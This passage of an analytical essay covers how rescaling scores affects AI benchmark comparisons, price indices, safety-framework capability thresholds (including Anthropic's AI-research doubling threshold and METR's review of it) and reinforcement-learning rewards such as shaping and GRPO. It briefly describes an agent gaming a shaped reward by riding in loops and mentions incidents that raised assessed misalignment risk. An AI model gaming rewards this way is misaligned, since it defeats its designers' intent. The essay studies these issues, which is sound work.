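Researchers could smooth out the jumps by drawing a straight line between the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and finding the date when it reaches 151.60. That date would depend on the spacing of the scores, since most increasing transformations would bend the line.

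Systems with equal scores may also differ in ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Some developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones, or the private benchmarks may test different skills. In either case, comparing models at equal scores on a public benchmark would understate the lag in ability, and no rescaling of the scores could correct the error.

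### A price index that needs the gaps

Statisticians who measure inflation can't rely only on matched scores, because they want one price index for a market in which better models keep replacing worse ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds such an index from 21,024 posted prices and an ability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The method is a hedonic regression, which estimates how price varies with quality:

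log(price) = α + β × ability + month effect.

The month effects show how prices change at constant ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, Zhu's main estimate is that the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following the prices of individual models gives a fall of only 7% a year, because most of the improvement comes from new models that sell at prices close to those of the models they surpass. (An earlier version of the paper gave a faster fall, but it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.)

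Zhu correctly writes that the ability scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the index. If we replace ability with a × ability + b, dividing β by a and adjusting α leaves all predicted prices and month effects unchanged. Zhu adds that "any rescaling" that stays constant over time leaves the month effects unchanged, but this holds only for positive affine transformations, because adjusting α and β can't make up for a transformation that changes the relative sizes of gaps in ability.

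A small example shows how much can change. In the first month, the only models on sale are A, with an ability of 1 and a price of $1, and B, with an ability of 2 and a price of $2. In the second month, the only model on sale is C, with an ability of 3 and a price of $2. The regression uses A and B to estimate what C would have cost in the first month.

| Ability scale | A | B | C | C's implied price in month 1 | Fall in price |
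|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | $4.00 | 50% |
| Squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | $6.35 | 69% |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | $3.00 | 33% |

The order of the models shows only that $2 bought B in the first month and a better model in the second. The size of the price drop comes from the assumed gap between B and C.

Zhu's own checks suggest that the gaps matter in practice. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the ability scale, and six of them showed signs that some models had trained on the questions. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32% when the ability estimates were treated as exact. With Zhu's main method, which allows for errors in those estimates, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to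 chance. Removing benchmarks changes the evidence as well as the scale, but Zhu rightly concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about the sizes of gaps.

Zhu also calculates a version that uses only the models' order. The lowest price per token fell by 37% a year among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, and by 57% a year among those above the 75th percentile. Any increasing transformation would leave both figures unchanged, but the second is sensitive to noise. When Zhu recalculated the second figure with other plausible values for the models' abilities, it ranged from 20% to 77% a year, because different models passed the threshold.

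## Setting and checking capability thresholds

Developers and governments also use numbers like these to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to act, for example by restricting access to the model.

A rule such as "restrict the model if it scores above 70" survives any increasing transformation, provided we transform the cut-off along with the scores. So does a rule with several cut-offs, such as "above 70 on virology and above 40 on laboratory planning", even if each test has its own transformation. A rule with a cut-off on an average may not survive. Suppose a developer will act if a model's average on two tests exceeds 5, and the model scores 9 and 2. The average is 5.5, so the developer acts. If we take square roots, the scores become 3 and 1.41, with an average of 2.21. The cut-off becomes 2.24, so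 the developer doesn't act.

| Rule | Rescalings it survives |
|---|---|
| The score exceeds a cut-off | All increasing ones |
| Each of several scores exceeds its own cut-off | All increasing ones, different for each score |
| The average of several scores exceeds a cut-off | Positive affine ones, the same for every score |
| The score has risen by more than a set amount | Positive affine ones |
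| The pace of progress has doubled | Positive affine ones |
| The score is at least double a reference score | Multiplication by a positive constant |

An average lets a high score on one test offset a low score on another. If serious harm requires both skills, a separate cut-off for each test also reflects the danger better than a single cut-off on the average.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

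The hardest case now in use is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced a way to check the pace of capability progress. Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted a two-piece line to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this for three break points, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

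The ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. The higher figure is based on very little data, because Mythos Preview is the only later model and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

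Like any ratio between gaps, the ratio of slopes survives positive affine transformations, but other increasing transformations can change it, as this invented case shows:

| Scale | Start | After 16 months | After 20 months | Early rise per year | Late rise per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 130 | 150 | 160 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| Ten times the original, minus 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 600 | 150 | 300 | 2 |
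| Points above 150 count half | 130 | 150 | 155 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Points above 150 count double | 130 | 150 | 170 | 15 | 60 | 4 |

When the estimate is 1.86, whether it meets a threshold of 2 depends heavily on the spacing of the index. If points after the break represented 8% more capability than points before it, the pace would have doubled, and nobody knows the spacing that precisely. The estimate of 4.3 is less sensitive, because later points would have to represent less than half as much capability as earlier ones to bring it below 2.

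### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, and gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the gains to human research, done without significant help from AI.
- The bend reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors.
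- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test ideas.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says it can't publish the details. The point about timing is correct, but it creates a problem because Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop. If a model's contribution appears only in later models, the index will show a crossing only after it has happened.

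The productivity argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. If the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. The fourfold figure is also uncertain, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

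Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out that a threshold has been crossed, reasoning that AI can't be speeding up progress if progress hasn't sped up. But a scale that compresses high scores can hide a speed-up. AI could also be making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described internal use of recent models as a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate of progress. If the rate would otherwise have halved, AI would be doubling it with no change in the index's trend.

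One version of the threshold holds under every increasing transformation of the score. Suppose a developer reaches a certain score in 12 months and would have needed 24 without AI. Both times refer to the same score, so changing the spacing of the scale affects neither. But the 24 months are hard to estimate because nobody observes them. Estimating them by extending the old trend line would make the answer depend on spacing again. Experiments in which some research teams work without AI would give better evidence but would be expensive.

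### One jump or a faster pace

In later system cards, Anthropic interprets the bend as a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were back on the old trend line, though R&D World gives Opus 4.8's score as 155.5, based on only 11 benchmarks. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 put that model about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic reasoned that a feedback loop would have pushed it further above the line. When Opus 5 also scored above the line, Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". By September it had concluded that the jump was probably "a one-time event".

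The scores themselves change whenever Anthropic refits the index with new data:

| Model | Score when first reported | Score in the September fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 162.0 |

With a cut-off of 161, Mythos 5 would have been above the threshold in June and below it in September. This is not a rescaling, because both the evidence and the order of the models changed. In the September fit, the index rose 2.5 points in the 84 days between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, or about 11 points a year, which is no faster than before the jump. This supports Anthropic's reading, but only weakly, because the uncertainty range for each score is more than nine points wide.

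A single jump can also look like a doubling of the growth rate if people measure too soon. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year, then jumps by 6 and continues at its old pace. Over the six months that include the jump, it rises 13 points instead of 7, a ratio of 1.86. Over a year the ratio is 1.43, and over two years it is 1.21.

METR reached a different conclusion from Anthropic's after eleven weeks of work at the company. It estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's index since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not have been surprised by a factor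 of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check this judgment.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. That guess can be converted into a speed-up factor in more than one way. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added 80% of the increase, or 0.72. Adding 0.72 to the old pace gives a factor of 1.72. Subtracting it from the current pace leaves 1.18 as the pace without AI, and dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a factor of 1.61. Both factors are below 2, but they would be 2.6 and 2.1 if the pace had tripled.

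Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher true factor plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

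In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected, citing METR's estimate. The evidence favours Anthropic on whether the model could replace researchers, since METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz has the better case on the pace of progress. No available evidence can distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a 2-fold one, so a rule that requires a clear doubling will trigger late. If missing a crossing is worse than a false alarm, Anthropic should act once there is a substantial chance that AI has doubled the pace, and METR's figures leave such a chance.

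### Operations, hours and success rates

Some thresholds avoid the problem of spacing by using units with a fixed meaning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nobody can rescale this count, and developers can estimate it before training begins.

But the count measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. If the computation needed for a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, as estimated, it fell 11-fold between August 2024, when the Act came into force, and December 2026. A model trained with 9 × 10²³ operations, well below the threshold, can now match one that needed 10²⁵ then. Sara Hooker made a similar objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and added that developers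 can improve models after training or give them more computing time to answer.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute thresholds work best as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The EU AI Act partly uses its threshold this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

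An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also defined its doubling threshold in terms of effective compute, which counts a better training method as if it were extra computing. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold. That claim holds in any unit of compute, but like other compute-equivalent gains, it can depend on the score at which people compare methods.

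Hours of human work are closer to what people care about than raw scores are. One of Anthropic's research tasks asks a model to make a piece of code run faster. A 4-fold speed-up counts as one hour of human effort, a 200-fold speed-up as 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up as 40. Going from 200-fold to 300-fold therefore adds 32 hours, while the much larger increase from 4-fold to 200-fold adds only 7. The same models pass whether the cut-off is written as 300-fold or as 40 hours. That cut-off stopped being useful because Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Once models pass nearly every cut-off in a set of tests, the tests can no longer show that a model is safely below the capability threshold.

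Time saved can also be a poor measure of danger. Anthropic tested how much Mythos 5.2 could help with biological research by having teams of experts use it to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Saving three weeks on an unworkable plan is less worrying than saving even three days on a workable one. A rule with separate cut-offs for days saved and feasibility would account for this and survive rescaling. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to say in advance what results would trigger the threshold.

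Success rates depend on the mix of problems. CoBench, another of Anthropic's internal tests, measures whether a model can find the causes of faults that the company's engineers once had to diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. A model that solves 80 out of 100 such problems would pass that threshold if the designers added 50 easy ones it could solve. A model with a higher score may also be less useful. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, but Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

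### Risk levels and risk matrices

Many safety frameworks use named levels instead of numbers. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. These levels form an ordinal scale, which is enough to decide which safeguards a model needs because the decision depends only on the level the model has reached.

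Some definitions of levels still rely on the sizes of gaps. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a lasting speed-up in which a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. To apply this rule, people have to decide whether a later improvement is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

Named levels also leave the size of a change unclear. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell that the assessed risk rose, but not whether it rose by 10% or by a factor of ten.

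A risk matrix combines levels of likelihood with levels of severity. Organisations often number each set of levels from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. The last column of the table assumes that each level is ten times as likely or as harmful as the one below it.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Product if levels run from 0 to 4 | Relative expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
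| Unlikely nuisance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Middling risk | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 100 |

If the levels are numbered from 0, the catastrophe ranks below the nuisance. Even with the usual numbers, the catastrophe gets a much lower product than the middling risk, although their expected harm is the same. Adding the levels would give the right order, with 6 for both the catastrophe and the middling risk and 4 for the nuisance. This works because each step up in level multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, so adding levels is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

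*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that multiplication isn't the only problem with risk matrices. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each at 0.5. It rates a risk low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, and its expected harm is 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14. If the likelihood and severity of every risk add up to 0.75, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, so tossing a coin would be a better way to pick the worse of the two than using the matrix. Cox also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

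E. S. Levine replied in 2012 that designers can avoid many of these errors by making each level a fixed multiple of the one below. If every level covers a tenfold range, the expected harms within one cell of the matrix differ by at most a factor of 100. So if one cell's two levels add up to at least 2 more than another's, every risk in it is at least as large as any risk in the other. Mistakes can still occur when comparing cells whose totals are equal or differ by 1. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register uses this design, with each level about five times the one below in both likelihood and number of deaths.

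Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, defends risk matrices because they help people discuss risks and choose which ones to study further, and because the alternative is often unaided intuition. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to list risks for further study. It is weaker when a developer uses one to decide that a model is safe to release, because people know least about the likelihood of the rare catastrophes that matter most to that decision.

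## Rescaling the reward used to train a model

Unlike a benchmark score, which measures a finished model, a reward helps shape the model during training. Rescaling a reward therefore matters if it changes the behaviour that training pushes the model towards.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, usually treats the agent as moving through a series of states, such as positions in a game. The agent receives a reward at each step, and its return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

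return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's. Expected return is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

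### Multiplying, adding and squaring

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the optimal policies stay optimal. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the optimal policies if all episodes have the same length, because every return then changes by the same amount. If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, adding a constant can change which policies are optimal.

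Suppose an agent can end the episode in three steps by reaching a goal worth 10, or wander for 20 steps until time runs out and earn nothing. Without discounting, the returns are 10 and 0. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, they become 13 and 20, and wandering is better. Subtracting 1 from every step instead favours shorter episodes, which can make giving up better than reaching the goal. If the goal is 15 steps away and the agent can give up after one step, the return for reaching the goal falls from 10 to −5, while the return for giving up falls only from 0 to −1.

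A language model usually gets a single reward for a whole answer, and adding a constant to that reward doesn't change which answers training favours. Adding a constant to the reward for each token would favour long answers if the constant were positive and short ones if it were negative.

Other increasing transformations change the agent's attitude to risk. A sure reward of 5 is better than an even chance of 0 or 9, which is worth 4.5 on average. After squaring, the sure reward is worth 25 and the gamble 40.5, so the gamble is better. Squaring can change the best choice even when outcomes are certain, because returns are sums of rewards. Rewards of 3 and 3 add up to more than rewards of 5 and 0 (6 versus 5), but their squares add up to less (18 versus 25).

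The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explained in the 1940s what gives such gaps meaning. They proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique up to positive affine transformations, which puts them on an interval scale. For example, if someone is indifferent between a sure B and an even chance of A or C, B's utility is halfway between the utilities of A and C.

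### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 at its destination. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then earn more by going round in a loop forever than by arriving. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle did this, riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

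The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step forward, it falls by 3 with each step back, so a loop earns no bonus. This works for any path because the extra rewards telescope. Over T steps, they add up to

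[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with height in physics, where the energy gained by climbing depends only on where the path starts and ends.

The last potential in the sum drops out if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end. In an endless episode, the discounted last term approaches zero if the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the order of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same.

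Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and proved that no other added reward is safe in every environment. Jenner and colleagues later showed that this holds even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose among the rest.

Potential shaping can also make a constant bonus harmless by changing the bonus on an episode's last step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), except that states where an episode ends must have a potential of zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a bonus c of 1 per step, the bonus on the last step would have to be 10, the discounted sum of the bonuses the agent would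 have received by continuing forever. Every return then rises by 10, however long the episode is.

A change that preserves the optimal policy can still affect how quickly training finds it. Many learning methods keep an estimate of the return from each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the best possible potentials. It learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a suitable constant to the potentials could make up for bad initial estimates.

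### Different uses tolerate different changes

Reward functions have many uses besides finding an optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function are harmless for many of these other uses. The table gives the paper's main results, excluding those about rewards for moves that can never occur.

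| Use of the reward | Harmless changes |
|---|---|
| Finding the optimal policies | Multiplication by a positive constant, potential shaping, and any other change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Predicting an agent that usually, but not always, picks the better action | Potential shaping |
| Choosing between gambles over whole episodes | Multiplication by a positive constant, and potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
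| Predicting noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Calculating the return of a whole episode | Potential shaping with zero potential at all starting states |
| Predicting noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | None |

The third row is a form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, because those two changes to the rewards amount to a positive affine transformation of the returns.

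Multiplying rewards affects noisy choices. If the odds of preferring one option to another are e raised to the gap in their returns, doubling every reward makes the choices more consistent. In the last row, people can also compare a single step with no step, so that step's reward can be calculated exactly from the odds. As with Michell's point about ability scales, people who never made mistakes would reveal much less, because a slight preference would look the same as a strong one.

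The first two uses are also unaffected by moving reward between the possible results of an action, provided its expected reward stays the same. This can be dangerous if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two results with equal probability, and the alternative is a sure reward of 3. Rewards of 4 and 6 for the two results have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so the action is better than the alternative under both versions. But if the first result becomes 90% likely, the averages are 4.2 and 1, and the action is better only under the first version. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions that agree perfectly in training can differ without limit wherever a new environment behaves differently.

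For the same reason, watching someone's behaviour can't fully reveal their aims. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this matters little if you only want to imitate the behaviour, but a lot if you want to know what the person is trying to achieve.

### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection, the simplest way to use a reward model, requires no further training. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the answers to each prompt matters, so applying any increasing transformation to the rewards leaves the choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs between prompts.

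*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated one, which depends only on where the answer ranks among the answers the language model would write. An answer that scores higher than 90% of them stays at the 90th percentile when the rewards are rescaled.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use these ranks to predict how good the chosen answer will be. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers whose reward ranks at quantile u, the expected quality of the best of n is

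∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ describes how likely the highest-scoring of n answers is to come from each part of the ranking. With 64 answers, it comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time. If a reward model ranks most answers well but ranks the very top ones badly, selection can therefore get worse as n grows, and no increasing transformation of the scores can help. In one experiment, a reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without the questions. The share of correct choices peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. On real sets of answers with the questions included, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

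Gui and colleagues also prove that a larger n never hurts if the reward is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, but eventually hurts if extreme errors are common enough. This result assumes a scale on which the reward is the sum of quality and error. Replacing every score s with eˢ makes very high scores much more extreme without changing any choice. The shape of the score distribution alone therefore can't show whether a large n is dangerous.

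### Training with a penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely it is than the starting model to give that answer. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the best policy for this objective is

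π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

new odds = old odds × exp(gap in reward / β).

Only the gaps between rewards for answers to the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt is harmless, even if the constant differs between prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps are also all we can estimate when people compare answers to the same prompt, as they usually do. If a poem gets a reward of 5 and a proof written in response to a different prompt gets 3, we therefore can't conclude that the poem is better.

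Multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the optimal policy unless we multiply the penalty coefficient β by the same factor. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. If we double the rewards, that rises to 88%, just as if we had halved β. We therefore can't tell how strong a penalty with a β of 0.1 is unless we also know how widely the rewards vary. If the factor differs between prompts, changing β can't restore the original policy, because a single β can't offset several factors.

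Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model in its usual form have a natural unit. When people prefer one answer to another at odds of 3 to 1, the two rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 3. With β set to 1, training multiplies the starting odds by 3, so two answers that began equally likely end at 75% and 25%.

The spacing of the rewards matters as well as their unit. If three answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the best policy with β = 1 gives the top answer 67% of the time. Squaring the rewards raises that to 99%.

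### GRPO and the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular method for training models to reason. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If we replace every reward R with aR + b, where a is positive, subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. GRPO therefore tolerates any positive affine transformation, even a different one for each prompt. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation isn't quite exact.)

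| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 110, 120, 130 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1, 4, 9 | −1.11, −0.20, 1.31 |

If an answer can only pass or fail, every increasing transformation of the reward is harmless, as it is for right-or-wrong marks on a benchmark. The same is true when each prompt gets only two answers, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes.

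Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified a drawback of this tolerance in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because the rewards for those prompts have small standard deviations. Their alternative, "Dr. GRPO" (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

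*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes it easy to compare GRPO and Dr. GRPO for pass/fail rewards. If σ is the standard deviation of a group's rewards, the group's update is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO, other things being equal. In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.50 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is. The group with one right answer therefore gets an update 66% as large as the evenly split group's under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates the effect when it describes GRPO as responding most strongly to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Under GRPO, a single right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer in the evenly split group, but the evenly split group still changes the model more.

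We can also see what GRPO is aiming at. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that, with exact averages in place of samples, GRPO divides the ordinary update for a prompt by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of passing. Ordinary updates increase the average of p over all prompts. By a little calculus, the divided ones increase the average of

2 arcsin(√p).

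GRPO's objective averages an increasing transformation of each prompt's pass rate that stretches both ends of the scale. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 5% to 15% increases the objective 1.7 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. Averaging after such a transformation can change which policy scores higher. On two prompts, a policy with pass rates of 5% and 58% has a higher average pass rate than one with 15% and 45%, but the second policy scores higher on GRPO's objective.

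Dr. GRPO therefore has the right objective for someone who wants as many passes as possible. Someone who cares more about the first successes on hard problems might prefer GRPO's objective, though it gives the same extra weight to removing the last few failures on easy problems.

Dr. GRPO also removes a separate bias towards long wrong answers, which comes from dividing by an answer's length. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. They removed this division and the division by the standard deviation together, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

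The table sums up how much freedom each method leaves in choosing the rewards.

| Method | Changes to the reward that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any increasing transformation, different for each prompt |
| Training with a fixed penalty β | Adding a constant, different for each prompt |
| Training with β multiplied by the same factor as the rewards | Multiplying all rewards by one positive constant, and adding a constant that can differ between prompts |
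| GRPO | Any positive affine transformation, different for each prompt |
| GRPO with pass/fail rewards or two answers per prompt | Any increasing transformation, different for each prompt |
| Dr. GRPO | Adding a constant, different for each prompt |

Without a penalty, multiplying all the rewards in Dr. GRPO by one positive constant changes only the size of the training steps, which developers can undo by adjusting the learning rate. For example, the RLOO method compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the factor is 8/7.

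### How the division works in practice

Experimental results on the division are mixed. Ge and colleagues defend it as a way to adjust the step size to each prompt. When nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, the objective curves less, so training can safely take larger steps. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the division improved learning for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically significant difference for one with 7 billion.

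The division is more harmful when small differences in reward are mostly noise. If a reward model gives two answers 7.01 and 7.02, GRPO treats them exactly like answers with rewards of 3 and 9. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

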